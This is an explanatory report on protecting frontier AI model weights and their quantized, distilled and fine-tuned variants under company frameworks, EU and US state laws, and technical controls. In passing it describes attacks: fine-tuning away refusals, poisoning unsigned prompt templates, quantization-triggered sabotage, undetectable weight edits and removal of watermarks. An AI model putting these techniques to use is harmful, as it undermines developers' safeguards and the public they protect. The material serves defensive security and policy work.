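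In a later lapse, disclosed in August 2026, Anthropic ran a large volume of contractor conversations without its bioweapon classifiers, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also described a separate security incident, which it contained within 90 minutes of learning of it, and said that nobody took model weights. The contractor conversations show that a company can assign a model the right tier and still fail to apply that tier's safeguards everywhere people can use the model.

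In the same month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggested its upcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt at that level until the company has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached that level, but the rewrite was still in progress when it disclosed the evidence, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

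OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It let some Astra training and evaluation continue under stricter new security requirements, but kept a significant number of other Astra workloads paused. Compliance with the framework depends on whether the new requirements amount to the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI did not describe them that way. However, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, so it could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun.

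OpenAI's emergency measures came closer than its written framework to a rule for whole families of models. OpenAI applied its strictest security to workloads involving Astra models and to all cyber-related work, whichever model did it. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model). The monitoring rule would cover a distilled student as capable as Sol, whatever its name or parent model, provided OpenAI had measured its capability correctly.

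## How laws define a derived model

Governments have begun to turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties, but a law protects a variant only if the law's definitions cover it. Legislators have tried three tests: how much computing power was used in training, which method produced the variant, and what the variant can do. Most laws rely on computing power because a developer can estimate it before training ends, long before anyone has tested the model.

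Three files show where the tests disagree. Suppose the example company pretrained its parent model of 1 trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens. For large models that use all their weights on every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in training:

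C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, so training the parent took about 2 × 10^26 operations. The first file is a 4-bit build of the parent, which needed no further training. The second is a distilled student with 100 billion weights, a tenth as many as the parent. The company pretrained it separately on the same text, which took 2 × 10^25 operations, and then trained it on the parent's answers. The last is a version that a bank fine-tuned on the company's servers with 10 million tokens of its own documents, which took about 6 × 10^19 operations per pass.

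### The American threshold of 10^26 operations

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin calls it the first US frontier AI safety law (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

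New York and Illinois have adopted the same number. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

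Illinois SB 315 counts computing power used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward its threshold. Without this clause, a developer could stop pretraining at 9 × 10^25 operations, add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and argue that neither stage had crossed the threshold.

The 4-bit build falls under all three laws on any sensible reading, because the same 2 × 10^26 operations produced its weights. The bank's version is also covered, since its training total is the parent's 2 × 10^26 operations plus a negligible amount.

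The distilled student does not count as a frontier model under these laws. The company pretrained it separately, so it is hard to describe as a modification of the parent, and its own training compute is a fifth of the threshold. If the parent writes 10 million answers of 8,000 tokens each and the company keeps the best million, generating all 10 million adds about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the student's total. The student could still be dangerous, since these laws do not use test results to define a frontier model.

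This gap will narrow for future models if developers keep using more computation. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A parent trained with 10^27 operations could have a student that reaches the 10^26 threshold with a tenth of the computation. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

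Counting the original training run also creates a problem for customers. Suppose a large bank spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading of the law, the total includes the original run, so the bank might count as having trained a frontier model. It would also exceed the $500 million revenue limit. Lawmakers almost certainly didn't intend this. An amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly provided that an unaffiliated person who makes a "modified or derivative version" becomes a frontier developer only by meeting the definition for that version, and that the original developer isn't responsible for it. The engrossed text of the bill lacks that clause.

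### The European Union's broad idea of a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the European market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the parent and the student both exceed the EU threshold.

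The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that distillation, quantization and merging make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and whatever the provider develops downstream of that run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the law means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

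Under this reading, the 4-bit version is legally the same model as its parent, so the duties to secure the parent and keep assessing its risks also cover the 4-bit version. An unreleased helpful-only version would also count as the same model, since it comes from the same pretraining run. This resembles the inheritance rule in company frameworks, but the Commission expects measures to be proportionate to the risk, so a provider could argue that a weaker version needs less protection.

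The same reading can also delay compliance. Providers of models that reached the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the extension covers those models throughout their lifecycle. A provider that makes a 4-bit version today of a model released in June 2025 can apparently use the 2027 deadline for that version too.

The distilled student is harder to classify. The guidelines list distillation among the ways a provider develops a single model, which suggests that the student counts as the same model as its parent. But this student had a large pretraining run of its own, which would normally start a new lifecycle. For the example company, the classification makes little difference because the student exceeds 10^25 operations on its own. A student pretrained on less than half as much text would fall below that threshold, and its classification could then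 decide whether the cybersecurity duty applies.

The Commission's rules for adding up computation make this more likely. Providers need not count the computation that trained a parent model used in distillation, but they must count the computation used to generate private training data, including answers they later discard. A provider that builds a model from existing weights must also count the computation that trained those weights. If the company started its student from a damaged copy of the parent, as Lee and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments, it would have to add the parent's 2 × 10^26 operations. If it started the same student from random weights, it would count only the student's own training and data. Two models with nearly identical abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

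### When a customer becomes responsible

The guidelines have a different rule for a company that modifies someone else's model. It becomes the provider of the result only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". This is a capability test in principle, but the Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

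A third of the example parent's training compute is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The bank would need to fine-tune on 11 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, and it used 10 million. If the bank doesn't know the parent's total and can't estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of the first threshold, but still equivalent to 550 billion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

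The bank might not count as the modifier, because the training ran on the company's servers. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the company controls them, the fine-tuned version is probably part of the company's model and covered by its existing duties. That is better for security, since the bank can't protect weights it can't download.

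Computation is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's dangers. Attackers have removed refusals in dozens of training steps, and OpenAI made gpt-oss better at biology by training it on a specialised dataset. A customer could do either to an open-weight model with far less than a third of the computation used to train the original, and so avoid a provider's duties. The Commission calls its criterion "primarily forward-looking" and acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it.

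### Tests based on capability

Under EU law, a model has systemic risk if its abilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Computation above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption with benchmark results and other evidence, but not by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission treats a dangerous model with good mitigations as still dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a small but capable student model could come under the stricter rules.

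The comparison is with the current frontier, and the Commission expects the level to change as models improve. The comparison doesn't measure whether a stolen file is dangerous. A student that matches last year's best model may no longer count among the most advanced. If it also falls below 10^25 operations, its provider has a good argument that the extra duties don't apply.

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, allows a lighter assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the provider has already assessed fully. A 4-bit quantized version should qualify easily, and a distilled student might if it scores no higher than its parent on the relevant tests. The lighter assessment does not by itself reduce the security that either model's weights need. The Code does exempt a model from its security commitment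 if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is the sensible comparison for small students.

### Laws that named the method

The original RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). The Act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

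Each part of that definition would have caused arguments. A student trained by reinforcement learning, with the parent grading its attempts, does not clearly fit the phrase "supervised learning". It was also unclear how much ability a student could lose and still be "similar". The cost test could have excluded the example student. If training the parent cost $200 million, pretraining the student at the same price per operation would cost about $20 million. Distilling it on 8 billion tokens of the parent's answers, with none discarded, would cost about $20,000. The student would have met the test only if New York counted its pretraining as part of the distillation technique.

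New York's legislature removed the distillation clause before it applied. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition follows California's. New York was the first state to address the gap in its law, but it reopened the gap when it stopped naming distilled models. Developers are at least spared a separate New York definition.

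California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, had the most detailed definition of a variant. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). According to the National Law Review, fine-tuning above that amount, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model.

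The 4-bit build fits the category of modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, and the bank's version fits the fine-tuning category. The bill also extended the developer's security duties to derivatives the developer controlled. But even this bill, the strictest of the American ones, would have left out the student. Each category of derivative covers only copies of a model, and the student was trained separately. Its training also used only 2 × 10^25 operations, too few to make it a covered model.

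### The withdrawn export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of advanced closed models to its list of controlled exports, under the code 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting their weights to any country required a licence. The department would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, including Australia, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and denial for everyone else.

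The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treated foreign-made weights as controlled even after someone modified them by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". A 4-bit build was therefore under the same export controls as its parent, and so was the bank's version once merged into the full weights. The student, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, needed no licence.

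The rule also excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the capability of the best published open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Weights derived from an open model were excluded too, unless the extra training was substantial. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the limit on extra training as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

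Approved operators of data centres abroad could fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of its original training operations. To store its weights, they had to use machines that held no other organisation's data and cap the output of every interface that could reach the weights. If the weights could be copied out within six months at that cap, only narrow interfaces, such as one for answering users, could have access. The six-month threshold is about 1 megabit per second for the 2-terabyte parent and about 250 kilobits per second for the 4-bit build. If an operator holding both files calculated the limit from the parent's size, the build could be copied out in about six weeks.

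These conditions never applied. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to start, and AGORA now lists it as defunct. A later Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and, according to Crowell, left the choice of a computing threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. Tech Brew reports that the White House's review scheme leaves out open-weight models and that it is unclear how voluntary the scheme is. A voluntary review does not restrict sending weights abroad, whatever the threshold.

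### Securing the weights or reporting their theft

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU has a law in force that directly requires adequate security for the weights. The Commission has been able to fine providers for violations since 2 August 2026. But "adequate" is flexible, and the Act sets no security level comparable to RAND's.

The American state laws hold developers to their own promises. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for unreleased model weights. California has a similar requirement. A developer that promises to protect its 4-bit builds as well as their parent model must therefore do so, but it can comply with less protection if it promises less and describes its practices honestly.

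Reporting duties for stolen weights are narrow. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Illinois's definition also covers weights "accessed, modified, or exfiltrated without authorization", according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but it too depends on the result. A company that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt may have no duty to report it under these provisions, even though a warning would be most useful then.

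Once the duty applies, the deadline is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if the incident involves an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The three files under each law

The table assumes that the example company is large enough for the heaviest duties and sells its models in every jurisdiction.

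| Law | 4-bit build | Distilled student, a tenth of the size | Bank's fine-tuned version | Duty concerning the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Same model as the parent | Systemic risk presumed, either with the parent or on its own computation | Probably the company's model; the bank is not a provider | Adequate security, and reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier model | Outside the law | Frontier model | Follow a published security plan; report harmful thefts within 15 days |
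| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier model | Outside since the amendment | Frontier model | Follow a published safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from 2028 | Frontier model | Outside the law | Frontier model | Follow a published security plan; report harmful thefts within 72 hours |
| California SB 1047, vetoed | Derivative | Outside the bill | Derivative | Secure the model and its derivatives |
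| US export rule, withdrawn | Controlled | Outside the rule | Controlled if merged | Licence for export; security conditions for some storage abroad |

The laws agree that the 4-bit build is covered, which matches the evidence that rounding removes little of a model's ability. They also cover the bank's version, though mostly because it contains the parent. The definitions apply to models, and an adapter is not a model by itself, so a thief who took only the adapter would probably not have stolen a frontier model's weights. The bank would then have to rely on its contract and on data protection law.

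European and US laws treat the student model differently, mostly because of a tenfold difference in a threshold. In the three states, the company could store the student on an ordinary server, have it stolen by a criminal group and tell no one without breaching its duties under these laws, even if the student had passed the company's own danger threshold.

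## Tracking, locking and deleting the whole family of files

A developer can protect files that the law doesn't cover, such as a small distilled student model, but only if someone at the company knows they exist. Most controls on a model family therefore depend on a register of every file that records its parent, the method that produced it, its location, its security tier and the team responsible for it.

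### The register

The example company's register might begin like this.

| File | Made from | Method | Location | Tier | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, 16 bits | Pretrained checkpoint | Further training | Isolated storage | Strictest | Training team |
| Helpful-only version | Pretrained checkpoint | Training without refusals | Isolated test machines | Strictest | Safety testers |
| 4-bit build | Parent | Quantization | Ten serving sites | Strictest | Serving team |
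| Student | Parent's answers | Distillation | Development servers | Strictest until tests clear it | Small-model team |
| Stored answers | Parent | Text generation | Development servers | Strictest until tests clear them | Small-model team |
| Bank's adapter | Parent | LoRA | The bank's storage area | Set by the bank's data | Fine-tuning team |

The second column links the files into a family tree. If testers later discover a dangerous capability in the parent, software can use this column to find every file made from the parent and mark each one for review. Without the column, the company would have to ask every team what it had made, and a team could forget a file.

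Official guidance covers parts of such a register. For protecting model weights, RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, which, read literally, omits helpful-only versions, old checkpoints and abandoned student models. According to ASIS International, the EU's Code of Practice calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights of unreleased models. This covers more files but records where they are stored, whereas a register of variants must also record which model each one came from. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document intended to feed into an international standard, comes closest. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), it calls for a comprehensive inventory of assets that includes how they depend on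 one another.

A register can list any kind of variant, but it omits any that people fail to enter. The company can set its storage systems to reject weight files that have no entry, and it can search for stray copies, as RAND already suggests at SL2.

The usual way to search for copies of a model is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. A hash search therefore finds exact duplicates of the parent but misses a 4-bit copy. Comparing a sample of the weights in each large file with the parent's weights would also find quantized builds and merged models, but would still miss distilled models and encrypted files.

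### Signatures and lineage

A register entry is useful only if the file on the machine is the one the entry describes. Digital signatures provide a way to check this. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing models. One signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in a release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. The working group behind the format also plans to add details such as the model's version and the sources of its training data.

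The signature covers only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a 2026 paper on attacks that combine several components, notes that publishers often sign the weights but leave out the templates, which wrap the user's message in extra text before it reaches the model. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour without touching a signed file. Signing the entire release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack. However, operators still have to set up the check at download by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models.

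Signing protects against tampering but doesn't prevent theft, since a stolen file runs just as well with a valid signature. A signature on the parent model also doesn't verify its variants. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined this gap in the 200 most downloaded repositories of files in GGUF, the format most people use to run quantized models on their own computers. For 148 of the 198 that contained GGUF weights, an outsider could in principle obtain the original weights and any calibration data. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization and check the result.

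These files are public, and most were made by people other than the original developer. A frontier laboratory controls both the parent model and the conversion, so it can record whatever it likes. The study is still useful to the laboratory because it shows how much the record has to contain.

Liu and Tsai found no signing or lineage specification that requires publishers to tie a quantized file to its calibration data. A draft by Sharif, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers signing both full-precision and quantized weights, but it is an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard.

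### Guarding the conversion step

Software that quantizes a model or merges an adapter into it must read the parent model's weights. The machine that runs this software therefore needs the same protection as the parent, even if engineers think of the job as routine packaging. An intruder on that machine can steal the parent's weights or change the conversion software so that every new build contains a hidden fault.

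Theft is also harder to notice at this step because the software is supposed to write very large files. The register can help if each job has an entry before it starts. An approved 4-bit conversion of the example parent should read one file, write one file of about 500 gigabytes and send it to one known place. The job should stop if it produces a second output, or one of 900 gigabytes.

Distillation can expose the parent less, because the company can run the parent in its protected environment, save its answers and train the student elsewhere. The training machines then never hold the parent's weights, but the answers they hold may also need strong protection. This is harder if the parent grades the student during training, or if the student has to match the parent's probability for every possible token, because the files of saved probabilities are far larger than the parent.

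In its 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic described several controls that suit this step. Under two-party control, an employee requesting access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't use that account alone to reach the weights.

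Anthropic also protects its code by requiring cryptographic signatures for changes to sensitive repositories. Some changes need additional reviewers, and named teams own the critical parts. The build pipeline, which turns source code into the programs that run on Anthropic's servers, checks signatures under a framework called SLSA. Staff computers run only approved programs. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time but means that an AI model helps check the code that protects its own weights.

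Two-party control works for every variant when a person requests access, but it is weaker when software does. A company that converts and delivers builds every week will automate the work, so nobody will use a security key to authorize each job. Instead, someone has to approve the pipeline once, and each job inherits that approval. The approval should therefore list the permitted inputs, outputs and destinations, and changing any of them should require two people again. Two colluding employees can defeat the control, as can a reviewer who approves every request without reading it. Exceptions also weaken it, and Anthropic's list of planned improvements began with reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

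### Repeating the conversion

A developer can check a quantized build by having a separate team repeat the conversion on another machine and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the first machine did exactly what was recorded. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files whose publisher had disclosed the original weights, calibration data and software version. Using that information and the standard settings, they reproduced only one exactly.

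Two missing details explained most of the failures. First, the publisher had stored some parts of the models at a different precision from the standard recipe without saying so on the model's page. Second, processors can round differently. To calculate a × b + c, a chip can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations together and round once. The results can differ in the last digit, which occasionally makes the software choose a different scale for a block of weights and so changes the stored numbers. With the right recipe and the combined operation switched off, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on Intel-type processors and five on ARM processors.

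One attempt to recreate a publisher's calibration data from the same text produced values that typically differed from the publisher's by about 0.005%, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the finished model. Recording which text was used for calibration is therefore not enough. The developer has to keep the calibration file itself and put its hash in the signed record, along with the parent model's hash, the recipe, the software version and the compiler settings.

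A check that tolerates small differences would be easier for an attacker to pass. Liu and Tsai estimated that about 2 million small random edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could hide among the differences that untampered machines produce. They also made a few targeted edits, each too small for their statistical tests to detect, that caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Exact matching would have caught all of these edits, and the compiler setting that makes exact matching possible had no measurable effect on quality.

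Checking only a sample of the file saves work but misses small changes. Take the example model's 1 trillion weights in blocks of 256, or about 3.9 billion blocks, and suppose the checker repeats the conversion for a random 1% of them. If an attacker altered m blocks, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

P = 1 − 0.99^m

This gives more than 99.9% for 1,000 altered blocks but only 10% for ten. Since a few edits can change a model's answer, full repetition is much safer.

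The method works best for quantized builds, and it should also work for merged models because merging is simple arithmetic. Liu and Tsai tested only one family of quantization software, on CPUs, and GPU methods such as GPTQ may not produce identical files each time. Retraining a student model would cost about as much as training it the first time, and small rounding differences would probably still give different weights. For student models, a developer has to rely on a signed record of the training and on tests of the result.

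Repeating the conversion also can't detect a fault that was already in the parent model. If someone builds a model that behaves well at full precision and badly at 4 bits, as Egashira and colleagues did, an untampered conversion will reproduce the sabotage. The defence is to test the finished build.

### Encryption and separate keys

The company has to store each build and send it to the sites that will run it. RAND's table of controls recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. An intruder who copies an encrypted backup can't use it without the key, so the secret the company has to protect shrinks from 500 gigabytes of weights to a 32-byte key. This helps only if the key is much better protected, because limits on outgoing data can't stop the theft of something so small.

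A developer that encrypts every variant with one key would expose the whole family if that key were stolen. Separate keys for each variant and each site limit the damage. The keys to one serving site would open only the builds there, and the company could withdraw them without interrupting other sites. This clearly benefits customers, because a thief with the key to one bank's adapter can't read another's. The benefit to the public is smaller, since a thief needs only the key to one dangerous build to cause harm.

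Encryption in storage protects all variants equally well, but only until the model runs. Some cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted weights, but Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that these take orders of magnitude more time and resources than ordinary inference. The serving machine therefore has to decrypt the weights first.

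Some researchers have tried to disguise a model's weights so that customers can run the model without being able to read them. This would matter most for variants on customers' own computers. One scheme, TaylorMLP, replaces certain weights with the coefficients of a mathematical approximation, which also makes the model run more slowly for anyone who hasn't paid for the original. Yang and colleagues attacked six models protected this way and recovered more than 99% of the protected weights in each, to within 1% of their true values. Attacking the largest, which had 13 billion weights, took under ten minutes and cost 22 cents. They argue that such schemes need formal security proofs, which TaylorMLP lacked. Until a scheme has them, a developer should assume that anyone who receives a disguised file can recover the original weights.

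### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights on a running machine from the people who operate it. The processor sets aside an area of memory that other software can't read, and encrypts data that leaves it. The processor also hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets others check remotely which program is running before they trust it.

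For a model family, the sequence could run as follows.

1. The serving machine in a partner's data centre starts the approved program in a sealed area.
2. The chip sends its attestation to the developer's key server.
3. The key server checks that the register allows this program to run this build at this site.
4. The server sends the key, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the area and begins to answer users.

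Ordinary tools already do parts of this. KServe, open-source software for running AI models, recently added support for decrypting models inside such hardware, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*.

The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between chips, so it depends on how the model uses the hardware. If encrypted transfers ran at 4 gigabytes per second, the one-time load of a 500-gigabyte build would take about two minutes. After that, each answer moves only a few kilobytes of text in and out. A small distilled model on one chip should therefore lose little speed. A full-sized model is harder to protect without slowing it down, because its chips constantly exchange intermediate results and each exchange may also need encryption.

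Confidential computing suits builds at partners' sites, hosted fine-tuning jobs and the conversion step, where many people may be able to reach the machines. It has known weaknesses. The approved program can read the weights, so a bug in it may let an attacker send them out. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker and its signing keys. Researchers have broken earlier hardware of this kind, including Intel's SGX. The Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted secrets from SGX, including the keys behind its attestations. An operator with physical access to the machines can also attack in other ways, such as by attaching equipment to the memory. Brown and colleagues describe security features in NVIDIA chips as promising but point out that not all inference servers have them. The technology makes attacks harder, but a developer that faces hostile states shouldn't rely on it alone.

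### Fewer files and expiry dates

The developer can also make the family smaller. If 4-bit builds are good enough for every customer, the example company can drop its three 8-bit ones. Its ten sites would then hold 30 copies instead of 60, and engineers would have half as many conversions to approve, record and check. There would still be ten sites to break into unless the company stopped serving from some of them, perhaps by giving up one kind of chip.

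Storing customers' adapters separately from the base model also keeps the set small and makes deletion easier. When a customer leaves, the company deletes an 8-gigabyte file and leaves the base model in place.

Expiry dates remove files that nobody has decided to keep. Each entry in the register gets a date, after which the storage system deletes the file unless its owner renews the date and gives a reason. For example, a 90-day training run that saves the weights every six hours produces 360 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each, and keeping one a week leaves 13. Late checkpoints are nearly as capable as the finished model, so each forgotten one could serve as a second parent model for new variants.

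Quantized builds are the easiest variants to delete, because a company that still has the parent and a complete conversion record can recreate the same file exactly. A student is expensive to recreate, and an adapter may be impossible to recreate once the customer has deleted the training data, so their owners will want later deletion dates.

### Deletion

Deleting a file on most computers only marks its space as free, and the data remain until something overwrites them. Secure deletion means overwriting the data, destroying the drive, or destroying every copy of the key to an encrypted file. Destroying keys is the fastest method for a large family of files. If a build has its own key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the build unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups. Decrypted copies on running servers remain, so the company has to shut down or clear those servers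 separately.

Anthropic lists procedures for securely destroying storage media among its ASL-3 measures. The UK code also includes secure disposal at the end of a system's life, according to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The security commitment in the European Commission's code stays in force until the developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them, so withdrawing a model from sale doesn't end the duty to guard it.

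A company can verify deletion only for copies it knows about. It can require two people to witness the destruction of the key, have each storage system sign a record of what it erased, and check that the file can't be restored from backups. Deletion is harder to verify in partners' data centres, where the company usually has to accept the partner's word or a certificate. Deletion also can't remove a copy that a thief has already taken.

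### Marking the weights

If a stolen model appears on the internet, a watermark (a pattern hidden in the weights) can show the developer whether the model is theirs and where it came from. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that held 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data centre or server a copy came from.

The method spreads each bit over many weights. The developer picks R weights and a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, then moves each weight up or down by a tiny amount:

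g = 6σ / √R

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer, a measure of how widely they vary. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by the plus or minus sign the pattern assigns it and adds up the results. If the bit is spread over 1 million weights, each moves by only 0.006σ. The shifts add up to 6,000σ, while the ordinary variation of the weights adds up to about 1,000σ, so the developer can detect the mark. To someone without the pattern, the weights look almost unchanged.

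Brown and colleagues marked a single layer, which took a tenth of a second on one chip, and then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits came out wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The margin may be narrower than this suggests, because a code of the size they describe can normally repair only about seven wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%. The fine-tuning was also short. They used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many, to repair a heavily compressed model in the same paper, and they did not report whether the mark would survive that.

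They didn't test deliberate removal either. A thief could rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so that the developer looks for the pattern in the wrong places. Brown and colleagues considered this kind of rearrangement as a defence. The developer might be able to undo it by aligning the stolen file with the original.

So far, how well the mark carries over to other variants has mostly been calculated rather than tested. Liu and Tsai found that one rounding step in a 4-bit file is typically about 0.27σ, roughly 45 times the shift in the example. Rounding therefore removes the shift from most weights. But the shift pushes about 2% of the weights across a rounding boundary, so they move by a whole step, and on average these larger moves add up to the same total. A mark in the parent should therefore survive in its 4-bit builds. It should also survive in a merged model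 if the adapter's changes to the marked layer are small. An adapter on its own carries no mark from the base, and neither does a distilled student, whose weights are new.

A single mark in the parent identifies the family but not the site of the theft. To identify the site, the company has to mark each copy differently, so its 60 copies would become 60 different files, each with its own hash to sign and register. A thief who steals copies from two sites could also compare them to find where the marks differ, then average them to weaken both marks.

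### Recognising a stolen model without a mark

Developers can also compare a suspect file directly with their own models. What they should look for depends on how the thief changed it.

| Suspect file | Evidence of descent | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Nearly every weight is within half a rounding step of the original | Rearranging the weights |
| Merged copy | The difference from the base has the simple structure of a LoRA update | Quantization, which blurs the difference |
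| Fully fine-tuned copy | Most weights are still close to the original | Long retraining |
| Distilled student | Only its behaviour resembles the teacher's | Training on several teachers or on public text |

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen's family-tree method shows that such traces can be enough to work out how models are related without any record of how they were made. But all these comparisons need the suspect model's weights, and a thief who sells access through a website won't provide them.

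In that case the developer can only ask the model questions. Some fingerprints rely on this. The developer trains the model to give an odd, specific reply to a secret question, then asks the suspect service that question. According to Yang and colleagues, watermarks and fingerprints hold up in tests against ordinary fine-tuning but offer no strong guarantee against an attacker who adapts to them. A distilled student would probably lack the fingerprint unless its training data included the secret question. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because many models learn from the same public text, some of which other models wrote.

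Searching widely also produces false matches. A test that wrongly matches one unrelated model in a thousand will raise about ten false alarms when run on 10,000 public models. After a match, a developer should compare the models more closely before accusing a competitor. No test will find a model that a state or a criminal group runs privately.

Confirming a theft can start a legal deadline. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. They must then update the report at least every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report must describe the model involved and the chain of events. A company with a good register can look up which builds, students and adapters were at the site on the day of the break-in,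 and tell affected customers as well as the regulator.
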